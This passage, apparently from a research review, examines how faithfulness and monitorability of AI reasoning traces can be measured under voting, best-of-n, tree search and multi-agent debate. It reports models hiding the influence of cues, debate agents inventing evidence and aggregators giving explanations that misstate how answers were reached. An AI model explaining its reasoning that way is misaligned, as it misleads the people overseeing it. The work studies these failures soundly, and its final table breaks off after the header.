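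It is weaker evidence about the models with normal traces. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that correct routes should always come with valid traces if the traces mean what they appear to mean. This standard is demanding because a trace contains hundreds of operations and one mistake invalidates it. If each operation had a 99.9% chance of being right, only 61% of 500-operation traces would be valid. The 97.7% validity on the Wilson mazes suggests that the model had learned to imitate the algorithm closely.

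The match weakened on harder problems. In a separate experiment with fewer training examples, 87.9% of correct routes had a valid trace when problems were within the training range of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, but only 51.8% did for problems of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Longer traces have more chances for error, but at a constant error rate per token the share would have fallen only to about 78%, assuming typical lengths of 2,250 and 4,250 tokens.

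Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes could also raise accuracy while lowering validity. For the Searchformer-style model on its own kind of maze, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1% while validity among correct routes fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This did not always happen. For the Wilson model, accuracy rose and validity stayed above 97%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude only that intermediate text can have a meaning that people understand, but does not have to.

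Validity still differs from faithfulness, because a model could write a perfect A\* trace but find the route by other means, or make one harmless mistake in a trace that it really used. In the maze setting, a researcher could test faithfulness directly by editing a valid trace so that it leads to a different legal route and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) could help extend such tests beyond mazes, because it expresses A\* searches for deductive problems in natural language. A researcher could then compare a model's ordinary-looking reasoning with the algorithm step by step.

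## How can multi-agent aggregation be scored?

Agents in a multi-agent system can read one another's output, unlike the separate traces or branches in the voting, best-of-n and tree-search systems described so far. An agent can therefore affect the final answer both through its own answer and by influencing what other agents write. A score that covers only the agent's own answer will miss its influence on the others.

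### Debate with a vote, and aggregating models

When a debate ends in a vote, anyone can check the vote, but it is less certain why agents revised their answers beforehand. An agent may switch because a peer's argument exposed a mistake, because most of the others disagreed, or because one peer sounded sure. Its revised response can cite a peer's argument in all three cases.

When a model aggregates the responses, the agents need not revise anything, and no visible formula determines the result. The model may copy the first response in the list or side with the majority, yet write as if it had weighed every argument. It may also ignore the responses and solve the problem itself.

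Here is a debate on the coat question, with invented results.

| Agent | First answer | Answer after reading the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (48 euros) | B |
| 2 | B (48 euros) | C |
| 3 | C (50 euros), "without any doubt" | C |

The vote returns C by two to one, and the system publishes agent 2's last response. That response says that a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out, and it doesn't mention agent 3. An added-mistakes test might find that the answer depends on this claim, which would give the response a good trace-level score. The reader would still not learn that agent 2 had worked out 48 euros before it read agent 3's response.

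### Replacing one agent, or averaging over all groups

The result of a replacement test depends on when the replacement happens. If the researcher changes only the final votes, agents 2 and 3 are both pivotal. If the researcher replaces a first response and reruns the rest of the debate, only agent 3 may matter. Agent 2 has no reason to switch from B if agent 3 starts with a correct solution, but agent 3 still persuades agent 2 to switch if agent 2 starts with a different correct solution. A study should state which test it used, because the first measures the effect of the votes and the second includes persuasion.

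Replacement and deletion can also disagree. Suppose three agents answer B, B and C, and an aggregating model always returns the answer of the first agent in its list. Its explanation credits all three equally. If a researcher makes agent 1 answer D, the system returns D. Making agent 2 or agent 3 answer D changes nothing. The normalised influences are 1, 0 and 0, the claimed weights are a third each, and the mismatch is

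$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Deleting agent 1 would hide this, because agent 2 would move to the top of the list and it also answered B. No single deletion changes the answer, so every influence is zero and the mismatch is undefined.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid the zeros by considering every possible group of agents. Let $v(S)$ be the probability that the system returns its original answer when only the agents in group *S* take part. With *n* agents in all, agent *j*'s Shapley value is

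$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where *N* is the full set of agents. As in the Shapley–Shubik index for voting, the agents join one at a time, and the value is the average change that agent *j* makes over all possible orders. The values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the full system and one with no agents, so they work naturally as shares of the credit.

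| Test | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Make one agent answer D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value, absent agents deleted | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value, absent agents answer D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

In the third row, agent 2 gets half the credit because the model would have followed it if agent 1 had been absent, even though the model used nothing from agent 2 in the actual run. Shapley values therefore describe how a system could reach an answer with different teams, which may not be how it reached this one. Using replacements for the absent agents describes this case better.

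The empty group, where the aggregating model sees only the question, is worth checking separately. If the model still returns B, then $v(\varnothing)$ is 1, the Shapley values add up to 0, and the agents may have contributed nothing. Any explanation that credits them would then be wrong.

The number of groups doubles with each added agent, from 8 groups for 3 agents to 65,536 for 16. For larger systems, a researcher can estimate the values from a random sample of joining orders. If the agents debate, the researcher has to run a complete new debate for each group.

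### Do the arguments matter, or only the answers?

An agent's influence may come from features of its response unrelated to the quality of its argument. A researcher can alter these features one at a time.

| What may decide the answer | Alteration |
|---|---|
| The number of agents on each side | Add reworded copies of a minority response |
| Position | Shuffle the order of the responses |
| Stated confidence | Swap the confidence statements between responses |
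| Arguments | Keep every answer but break the logic of the arguments |

In the example with the aggregating model, the three responses can be ordered in six ways. Agent 3 comes first in two of them, so shuffling changes the answer from B to C a third of the time, which no one could predict from an explanation based on the merits of the responses.

For the last row of the table, the sensitivity to arguments can follow the pattern of the best-of-n test for a scorer:

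$$A = P(\text{answer changes after breaking the arguments}) - P(\text{answer changes after rewording them}).$$

Suppose breaking the arguments changes the answer on 24 of 200 questions and rewording them changes it on 16. Then *A* is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. If switching the stated answers but not the arguments changes the result on 140 questions, the model relies mostly on the stated answers. However, switching the answers can make a response contradict its own argument, and a model may discount it for that reason. To avoid the same problem, the broken arguments should still appear to lead to the stated answer.

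In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) varied some of these features. Their agents solved puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. The agents debated each character's role, then voted on it. Wu, Li and Li report that pressure from the majority suppressed independent correction, while changing the order in which agents discussed the characters or making confidence visible brought limited gains in accuracy. The last finding leaves the influence question open, because accuracy can hide changes in individual answers and the order tested was not the order in which agents spoke.

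### Tracing a wrong answer to an agent

To find which agent to fix after a system gives a wrong answer, a developer can go through the responses in the order the agents wrote them, replace each wrong one with a correct one, and rerun everything after it. The failure began at the earliest response whose correction makes the final answer right.

In the coat debate, this points to agent 3's first response. Keeping agent 2 at B in the second round would also repair the answer, so agent 3's mistake and agent 2's acceptance of it were both failures. Which to fix depends on the system. If agent 3 is a weak model that the developer cannot change, it makes more sense to get agent 2 to check what it reads.

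The procedure can also assign blame to an agent only because it went first. If all three agents had initially answered 50 euros, a clear correct solution from any of them might have persuaded the rest, yet the test would identify only agent 1 as at fault. Inserting the correction separately at each agent's position would reveal this. If the correction repairs the answer at every position, no agent is more at fault than the others.

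### Does debate change what agents think?

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured what agents said about each other's arguments separately from how their answers changed. Groups of two or three language models debated 50 survey questions that have no correct answers, all about political and social issues. Some groups used only GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three models from the GPT-5.6 family, and some mixed Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each turn, the model received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test positions, or neither. It then wrote a reply, reported how far it agreed with its peer, and stated its current answer and position.

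The instructions had a large effect on reported agreement, but the models' answers rarely changed. Across the groups, models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly turns and in 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. In the two-member debates, they switched options from their previous turn in 4.1% to 5.2% of comparisons. These rates include any switches they would have made if just asked again. Over whole debates, they kept their original option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

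A vote after such a debate would usually give the same result as a vote before it. A published transcript that ends in agreement may therefore reflect the agents' instructions more than what decided the answer.

One of Qian's examples shows a related problem. Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls, but Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons: that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded both points and rewrote its position, but kept its answer. If a system published that final text, readers would see reasons that Inkling adopted after it had answered.

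Qian also tested the effect of an argument by replacing a peer's reply with neutral filler of about the same length. The model then rated its own earlier position text from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). In exchanges where both sides reported leaning towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the real argument. Inkling's averages differed less, at 6.97 and 6.84. This test is similar to the argument-breaking test above, but it measures endorsement of a text, and the filler removes the peer's stance as well as its reasons. Hao and colleagues (2026), whose design Qian describes, separated the effects of stance and reasons by comparing self-reflection, exposure to peers' stances alone, and exposure to their full reasoning.

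In a further test, Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose its peer. The peer then reported leaning towards disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7%, but switched options in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. These tests all concerned opinions, and agents may change their answers more readily on a sum they can check.

A disclosure score for peer influence would count how often agents acknowledge a peer's message when it changed their answer. Qian's turn-by-turn table allows a rough estimate. In the two-member debates, models switched options about 66 times after a peer had leaned towards disagreement, and in about 60 of those cases they reported agreeing with the peer, fully or with reservations. Models that yielded to a peer therefore usually indicated it. However, they did not have to say whether the peer's argument or the disagreement itself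 had changed their answer, and some of the 66 switches might have happened anyway.

### Does debate add anything to voting?

Researchers disagree about whether debate improves on a plain vote over the agents' first answers. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) describe the two main theories in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*.

Choi and colleagues (2025) modelled an agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers, to which the agent adds one for each peer that gives an answer. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads five peers, who on average also have a belief of 0.6. On average, three of them give the correct answer, and the agent's new belief is

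$$\frac{3 + 3}{5 + 5} = 0.6.$$

On average, debate has not changed the agent's belief. This holds only if the agent's belief equals the average of its peers' beliefs. If the peers' average were 0.8, the agent's expected belief would rise to 0.7. The model also includes only the agents' answers, so arguments have no effect of their own by assumption.

Debate can even make a vote less accurate in this model. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If debate makes all five agree without changing their individual accuracy, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

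Hu and colleagues (2025) used different assumptions and reached a more favourable result. In their model, each agent infers an underlying concept from the responses it reads. If at least one initial response fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept, debate can amplify that response, and under further conditions the final result beats the original vote. A single good solution can then outweigh several bad ones, which is impossible in a plain vote.

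Yoa and colleagues argue that both can be right in different circumstances, and that a system should hold a debate only when it is likely to help. In their system, a leader agent answers alone unless the token probabilities of its answer suggest uncertainty. It then consults one peer at a time. An explanation would have to indicate whether the leader consulted any peers, since they have no influence on answers it gave alone.

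The two theories predict different results on the influence tests. If agents respond only to counts, breaking the arguments should not change the answer, and every peer should have the same influence. If agents can choose a good solution for its content, breaking that solution's logic should change the answer more than breaking the others. A system's developers could run these tests to see which theory describes it better.

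Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blame the instructions agents receive for the failures of debate. They tested pairs of models on finding errors in other models' responses. Agents that competed to convince a judge made up evidence and used overconfident language. Agents that sought consensus repeated each other almost word for word, and strong agents gave up correct judgements to agree with weaker partners. For four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger model working alone. A collaborative version, in which a program checks that quotations match their source exactly, was the only type of debate to beat the stronger model on average.

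Chen, Niu and colleagues also prove that collaboration ranks above consensus-seeking and competition, but the ranking partly follows from their definitions, which use the worst possible outcome for competitive debate and the best for the other two. The behaviours they observed matter more for faithfulness. Invented evidence gives readers a false reason for the answer, and two near-identical arguments look like confirmation even though the second agent may have checked nothing.

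### How many independent agents are there?

A statement that ten agents agreed suggests ten separate opinions. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, the evidence is weaker. For *n* agents whose results have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent agents is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* equally correlated results reduces random error only as much as averaging $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

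Agents' results can be correlated even if the agents never communicate. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 10% of the time on hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of each. Samples on any one question are independent, but across the test their correctness has a correlation of 0.64, so ten samples are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Debate can raise the correlation further. If it raised the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8, the effective number of independent agents in a group of ten would fall from 3.6 to 1.2.

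The formula is exact for averages but only a guide for votes. The effective number is not a faithfulness score, but it can show that an explanation is misleading. For example, if a system reports that ten agents "independently confirmed" an answer, a developer can calculate the correlation before and after the debate and publish the effective number with the claim.

### What does the Supported Faithfulness Score measure?

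Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, applied the Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS) to 16 ways of checking claims against evidence. Five were debates, four were versions of Shin's own method, and the other seven included a direct answer from one model.

To calculate the score, a language model splits a response into single claims, $c_1$ to $c_N$. Two smaller models compare each claim with every passage *e* in the supplied evidence *E*. One rates how similar they are in meaning, and the other decides whether the passage implies the claim (1) or not (0). The score is

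$$\text{SFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{e \in E}\; \text{sim}(c_i, e) \times \text{verified}(c_i, e).$$

Suppose a response makes four claims. Passages imply two of them, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, and no passage implies the other two. The score is (0.9 + 0.7 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.40.

The table shows nine of the 16 conditions, for GPT-4o on 300 scientific claims from a benchmark called SciFact.

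| Condition | Accuracy | SFS | Share of direct answer's SFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.8% | 0.349 | 100% |
| Answer with retrieved text | 48.1% | 0.301 | 86% |
| One model, Socratic chain of thought | 54.1% | 0.221 | 63% |
| SocraSynth debate | 48.1% | 0.213 | 61% |
| DebateCV debate | 51.7% | 0.200 | 57% |
| Majority-vote debate | 53.6% | 0.006 | 2% |
| Socratic questions, no new evidence | 35.3% | 0.308 | 88% |
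| Socratic self-refinement | 21.1% | 0.333 | 95% |
| Shin's method (EGSR) | 48.2% | 0.343 | 98% |

Shin's main example is DebateCV, which kept 88% of the direct answer's accuracy while its SFS fell by 43%. Shin calls this combination the Debate Trap.

The far more dramatic result for majority-vote debate, 1.7% of the direct answer's score, reflects missing text. Shin explains that the vote replaced the reasoning with a "30-character verdict", which leaves almost nothing to compare with the evidence. The agents may have written well-supported arguments before they voted, and scoring a winning agent's last response would have tested that. A bare verdict should count as no explanation rather than an unfaithful one. Shin's text also includes a second debate method, UDPO, in this collapse, although the results table gives it 0.207.

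For the other conditions, the score measures how well a response matches the supplied evidence, not why the system gave its answer. An agent could adopt the majority's verdict and then write four claims that the passages support, and it would score high even though its explanation was unfaithful. The explanation "I changed my verdict because the other two disagreed with me" would be faithful, but no passage could support it, and Shin's procedure leaves out claims about the reasoning itself. Shin suggests that models often recall the verdict from training and that debate changes only the justification. If so, the justifications in the direct answers did not produce the verdicts either, even though they scored higher.

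The drop also occurs without debate. The score of one model using a Socratic chain of thought, with no peers, fell by 37%. In SocraSynth, the average score was already 0.156 in the first round, fell to 0.125 by the fourth and recovered slightly to 0.131 in the fifth. The fall during the debate is small compared with the gap between the direct answer and the first round, although scores for single rounds may not be comparable with those for whole responses.

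Shin's method scored well partly because it repeatedly checks claims against the evidence and removes or qualifies unsupported ones, with the same kind of test that the score uses. Its accuracy was 82% of the direct answer's, lower than DebateCV's.

### When does the information bound apply?

Shin also proves a limit on what debate can preserve. Let $O^t$ be all the agents' responses in round *t*. If the evidence affects later rounds only through earlier responses, then

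$$E \to O^0 \to O^1 \to \cdots \quad\text{implies}\quad I(E; O^{t+1}) \le I(E; O^t),$$

where *I* is mutual information, as in the semantic reasoning graph. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message cannot add information about its source. A vote is an extreme case. With three possible verdicts, its outcome carries at most 1.58 bits about the evidence, however long the evidence is.

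Shin lists four conditions: all agents share the same weights, the evidence appears only at the start, each round depends only on the one before, and the aggregation treats agents alike. The inequality needs only the second and third, but these are restrictive. An agent that keeps the evidence in its prompt can consult it again in every round, and Shin accepts that the bound does not cover such debates. In Qian's debates, for example, models reread the question and all the earlier replies at each turn.

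Shin also claims that aggregation must lose information whenever it maps different responses to the same output. This claim is too strong, because merging two responses that differ only in punctuation loses no information about the evidence.

The experiments give the theory limited support. Shin tested whether renewed access to the evidence was decisive by comparing EGSR with Socratic questioning that did not consult the evidence again. The second method scored 0.308, almost three quarters of the way from SocraSynth's 0.213 to EGSR's 0.343. The format of the discussion therefore seems to have mattered more than renewed access to the evidence. Shin also states that SFS does not estimate mutual information, so a falling score is consistent with the bound but does not confirm it.

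### Could people agree on the ratings?

Shin asked people to rate each response's faithfulness on a five-point scale and to say whether it contained an unsupported claim. Ten raters judged 30 items in Korean, and three judged 200 in English. Fleiss's kappa for the five-point ratings was at most 0.018, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three raters of the English items all gave the same rating on only 4.5% of them.

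Two raters took part in both groups. One's average rating was 0.80 points higher on the English set than on the Korean set, and the other's was 1.40 points lower. Shin presents this as evidence that a person's judgement is unstable. But the two sets contained different items from different benchmarks, so the differences could partly reflect the texts. Measuring stability would require the same people to rate the same items twice.

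Shin planned to test whether SFS correlated above 0.70 with human ratings but dropped the comparison because the raters disagreed so much, so the score has not been validated against human judgment. Shin relies instead on the score's stability, since the conditions ranked in the same order whichever of two models split the responses into claims. That check covered only three conditions, and two random rankings of three items match one time in six.

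The English raters agreed more on the yes-or-no question of whether a response contained an unsupported claim (pairwise agreement of 0.146 to 0.583) than on the five-point scale (−0.012 to 0.028). Raters in a multi-agent study may likewise agree more on a narrow question, such as whether a response says that another agent changed its answer, than on how faithful the response is.

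## Which scores change with the technique, and when is the change real?

Measuring faithfulness with one trace per question and again with best-of-16 will probably give two different scores. The explanations may be more or less faithful under best-of-16. But best-of-16 may also produce more correct answers, longer text or more consistent answers across runs, and any of these can change a faithfulness score.

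### Which scores can respond to the combining rule?

In the table, "Fixed" means the technique cannot change the expected score. "Mix" means the technique changes only which traces or steps the researcher scores. "Rule" means the score can depend on how the system combines its traces. The entries follow from the definitions of the scores, and few have been tested experimentally.

| Score | Majority voting | Best-of-n | Tree search | Multi-agent aggregation |
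|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence of each call's answer | Fixed: calls are independent | Mix: the scorer picks the trace | Mix: pruning picks the path | Rule: peers' replies are in the prompt |
| Dependence of the system's answer | Rule: other votes absorb a change | Rule: another trace may win | Rule: another branch may win | Rule: other agents may restore the answer |
| Disclosure and g-mean², for a hint's effect on each call | Fixed: calls are independent | Mix: the scorer may prefer silence | Mix: pruning may remove mentions | Rule: peers can pass the hint on |
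| Disclosure and g-mean², for a hint's effect on the system | Rule: the hint can flip unpublished votes | Rule: the hint can sway the scorer | Rule: the hint can alter pruning | Rule: the hint can sway the aggregator |
| Unlearning | Fixed: same weights and traces | Mix: the scorer picks the trace | Mix: pruning picks the steps | Mix: peers change the steps an agent writes |
| Prediction of the system's answers | Rule: voting makes answers steadier | Rule: the scorer affects the answers | Rule: the evaluator affects the answers | Rule: persuasion affects the answers |
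| Legibility and coverage | Fixed: same texts | Mix: the scorer picks the text | Mix: pruning picks the text | Mix: an aggregator may write new text |
| Semantic reasoning graph | Fixed: calls are independent | Mix: the scorer picks the trace | Mix: pruning picks the path | Rule: peers can change how an agent uses its steps |
| Influence and mismatch | Rule: the test replaces votes | Rule: it replaces traces and the scorer | Rule: it replaces nodes and the evaluator | Rule: it replaces agents |

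The entries in the voting column apply when the researcher averages over every trace. Scoring only the winning traces would change each "Fixed" to "Mix". "Fixed" also requires the same sampling settings with and without voting. A system that answers once can run with no randomness, but voting needs some, and that difference alone may change the traces.

If a "Fixed" score changes by more than sampling error, the most likely cause is a measurement fault, as with the jump for Claude Opus 4.5 in the January 2026 voting experiment. In the best-of-n column, a "Mix" score can move only as far as the limits on selection allow. A change in a "Rule" score is harder to interpret because accuracy, the judge and the re-run change rate can also affect it.

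### Why do dependence scores track accuracy?

Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using a dependence score, the share of questions on which a model's answer changes once it reasons in writing. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, by Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, repeated the comparison on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with 15 models from three families, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The largest Llama 2 model changed its answer on 8% of ARC-Easy questions, where its accuracy with reasoning was 92%, and on 61% of AQuA questions, where its accuracy with reasoning was 35%.

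Simple arithmetic accounts for much of that gap. Let $p_0$ be a model's accuracy without written reasoning, $p_1$ its accuracy with it, and *D* the share of answers that change. If both answers are right, they are the same, and if only one is right, they differ. Therefore

$$|p_1 - p_0| \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min(1,\; 2 - p_0 - p_1).$$

On ARC-Easy, the two accuracies were 92.35% and 91.80%, so *D* had to lie between 0.6% and 15.9%, however much the model relied on its reasoning.

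Weak models' preference for particular option letters complicates the comparison. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 99.6% of AQuA questions, while getting only a quarter of them right. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the share of unchanged answers by the share of questions on which the model repeats its letter after a shuffle of the options:

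$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P(\text{same answer with and without reasoning})}{P(\text{same letter before and after shuffling, without reasoning})}.$$

Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the score before this correction ($R^2$ = 0.025) and most of it afterwards ($R^2$ = 0.740), with more accurate models appearing less faithful. Bentham and colleagues suggested that capable models may hold in their weights the information that a trace spells out. They did not conclude that accurate models reason unfaithfully, and they cautioned against using this change rate to assess faithfulness.

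Part of the 0.740 may come from the correction itself. With four options, a model that always finds the right answer repeats its letter after a random shuffle only 25% of the time, and dividing by that rate gives it a corrected score of 4, while a model that always answers A gets 1. Bentham and colleagues also tried a version without this denominator, in which the options appeared in a different order with and without reasoning, and found an even stronger correlation ($R^2$ = 0.862). Given the limits on *D*, we would expect a correlation of this kind. A few of the underlying figures look wrong, since one appendix table gives three FLAN-T5 models of very different sizes identical results on ARC-Easy, but this is unlikely to explain such a strong pattern.

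The same limits apply when a technique raises accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without written reasoning and 70% with one trace. *D* can then be anywhere from 10% to 70%. If voting raises accuracy to 90%, *D* for the system's answer must be between 30% and 50%. A *D* that was 20% with one trace must therefore rise, and one that was 60% must fall, even though the model writes the same traces as before.

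### Can a metric detect more than wrong answers?

Accuracy also matters when researchers compare metrics with human judgements. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) uses a benchmark in which people labelled 1,303 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 340 traces labelled unfaithful, 233 (69%) ended in a wrong answer. The annotators could probably see which answers were wrong, as Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge, so the figure may partly reflect how they labelled the traces.

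Angdembay and colleagues scored each metric by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 633 traces with complete data, treating a wrong answer as the sign of unfaithfulness gave 0.696, better than any of the algorithmic metrics. The best algorithmic metric, a step-removal score similar to early answering, reached 0.651, but only after the score was reversed, because traces that people called unfaithful tended to depend more on their steps.

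When Angdembay and colleagues tested metrics separately on right and wrong answers, three reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 on right answers, but none did detectably better than chance on wrong ones. A language model prompted as a judge reached 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones across the full set. A metric can therefore look useful on a mixed set partly because it detects mistakes.

A better technique returns more right answers, which can skew comparisons of average faithfulness scores. The group averages that Angdembay and colleagues report give a step-removal score of about 0.27 for right answers and 0.39 for wrong ones. If a scorer raised the share of right answers from 60% to 80% and changed nothing else, the average would fall from 0.318 to 0.294. A researcher might mistakenly report that selection had made the explanations slightly less faithful.

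It is better to compare the techniques within groups of questions of similar difficulty than to compare only their right answers. Voting corrects the answers to some questions of medium difficulty, so the right answers after a vote include harder questions than the right answers of a single trace. Sorting the questions beforehand, with a separate set of single traces, uses the correct answers only to form the groups, which follows Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using them to score an explanation.

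Xiong and colleagues also found lower monitorability, measured by g-mean², on harder test questions. But as their models improved during training, accuracy and g-mean² rose together in some domains and moved in opposite directions in others, so no single correction for accuracy would suit every metric.

### What if the judge or the noise causes the change?

The choice of judge affects both the size of a disclosure score and the ranking of models. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 influenced traces. A keyword search gave an overall disclosure rate of 74.4%, keywords followed by three judges gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The methods disagreed most about hints that quoted an opinion. Among traces with those hints, the method combining keywords and judges accepted 883 that Sonnet rejected, and the reverse happened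 only twice.

Even if the same judge scores every technique, the acknowledgement rate can change just because the mix of hints changes, and the direction can depend on the judge. In Young's results, the combined method gave rates of 97.3% for opinion hints and 80.6% for hints about an automated grader, while Sonnet gave 53.9% and 77.7%. Suppose that with single traces, half the influenced answers follow opinion hints and half follow grader hints, and that voting leaves only those that follow grader hints. The overall rate would fall from 89% to 81% when measured by the combined method but rise from 66% to 78% when measured by Sonnet, even if the model acknowledged each kind of hint as often as before. Researchers should therefore report each type of hint separately and use at least two judges.

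Random variation between runs can also look like an effect of the technique. Suppose a model answers B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, and a researcher adds a mistake to its reasoning that doesn't change these probabilities. The table shows how often the new answer would still differ from the original one.

| System | Chance of answering B | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 70% | 42% |
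| Vote of 5 | 84% | 27% |
| Vote of 25 | 98% | 3% |

Without a correction, the dependence score would seem to fall from 0.42 to 0.03. The researcher has to measure each system's re-run change rate and subtract it.

Hint tests have the same weakness. Angdembay and colleagues collected cases in which a model answered wrongly, then answered correctly after a hint without mentioning it. When they asked the same questions once more with no hint, the model solved 59% of them, so it may not have needed the hint for many of these switches. They therefore treat each label as describing one sampled trace, and do not claim that the model could not solve the problem alone.

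### Do longer traces disclose more?

Nobody has compared all four combining rules under controlled conditions, but several studies have compared longer and shorter single traces. The first, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), tested reasoning models from early 2025. Chua and Evans added seven kinds of cue to factual questions and kept the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. A judge then checked whether the trace described the cue's effect, not just whether it repeated the cue.

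| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |

DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1, described the professor's influence 7% of the time. The advantage did not hold when the user simply asked "Are you sure?", as all the models then had rates near zero.

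Chance is unlikely to explain the differences. Repeating a question or slightly changing its prompt altered 1% to 5% of answers, whereas the cues typically switched 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. Length is a more serious concern, because a longer trace has more room to mention a cue and might mention it even when it had no effect. *Inference-Time-Compute*, an earlier research note on the same tests that covered only the Qwen and Gemini reasoning models, reports that reasoning models often wrote two to five times as much as the other models.

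The note partly addresses both concerns. The non-reasoning Qwen and Gemini models wrote 10 to 15 sentences on average, and acknowledging a cue takes only one. Telling non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors did not significantly increase how often they acknowledged cues. The reasoning models also had higher F1 scores, which penalise mentions of cues that had no effect. But the two groups of models differed in both training and how much they wrote, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either. Chua and Evans suspected that training with reward models had led the non-reasoning models to omit such acknowledgements.

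Guan and colleagues (2025) studied the connection between reasoning length and monitorability more directly in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and Xiong and colleagues credit them with identifying length as an important factor. But Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer responses during training could limit gains in monitorability even when it improved performance. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Gemma with DiffusionGemma, which writes text in blocks called canvases. DiffusionGemma reasoned more briefly than Gemma on every monitorability test but was about as monitorable.

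The length of a trace can also distort a metric directly. One of the scores that Angdembay and colleagues tested counts the steps in a trace that do not follow from the question and earlier steps. It seemed to detect unfaithful traces among those that reached the right answer, but the effect disappeared when they divided the count by the number of steps, so the score had mostly been measuring length.

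### Shorter reasoning can affect two metrics differently

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B to reason more briefly and measured the effects with two kinds of score. They used three training methods. ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds a fixed limit. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises deviations from it. GLP rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same problem. They used three target lengths for L1, which gave 15 trained settings to compare with the original models.

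For faithfulness, they used a normalised version of the prediction gain, with three other models guessing the trained model's answers to related questions, such as whether a patient with slightly different measurements has diabetes. If predictors are right with probability $a_{\text{no}}$ without the trace and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}.$$

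For the original Olmo3-7B, the trace raised prediction accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which closed 38.4% of the gap to perfect prediction.

To measure monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues had another model read the trace and judge whether a cue had influenced the answer. They scored these judgments with a version of g-mean² that allows for answers the original model would have given without the cue. Suppose a cue raises the share of suggested answers from 20% to 50%. The cue accounts for at least 30 of every 50 suggested answers, or 60%. If the monitor flags 45% of the suggested answers, its adjusted true positive rate is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The score multiplies this rate by the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the cue. The adjustment is approximate because it doesn't check whether the flagged answers are the ones the cue caused.

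NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but monitorability mostly held up. On questions where a model might adapt its advice to the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even when traces were up to 70% shorter. On medical questions with a misleading remark about what colleagues believe or what doctors usually diagnose, most losses were 0.1 or less. The exception, shown in the next table, was L1 with a target of 512 tokens.

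| Model, with L1 at 512 tokens | NSG before and after | Monitorability, user's views | Monitorability, medical remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
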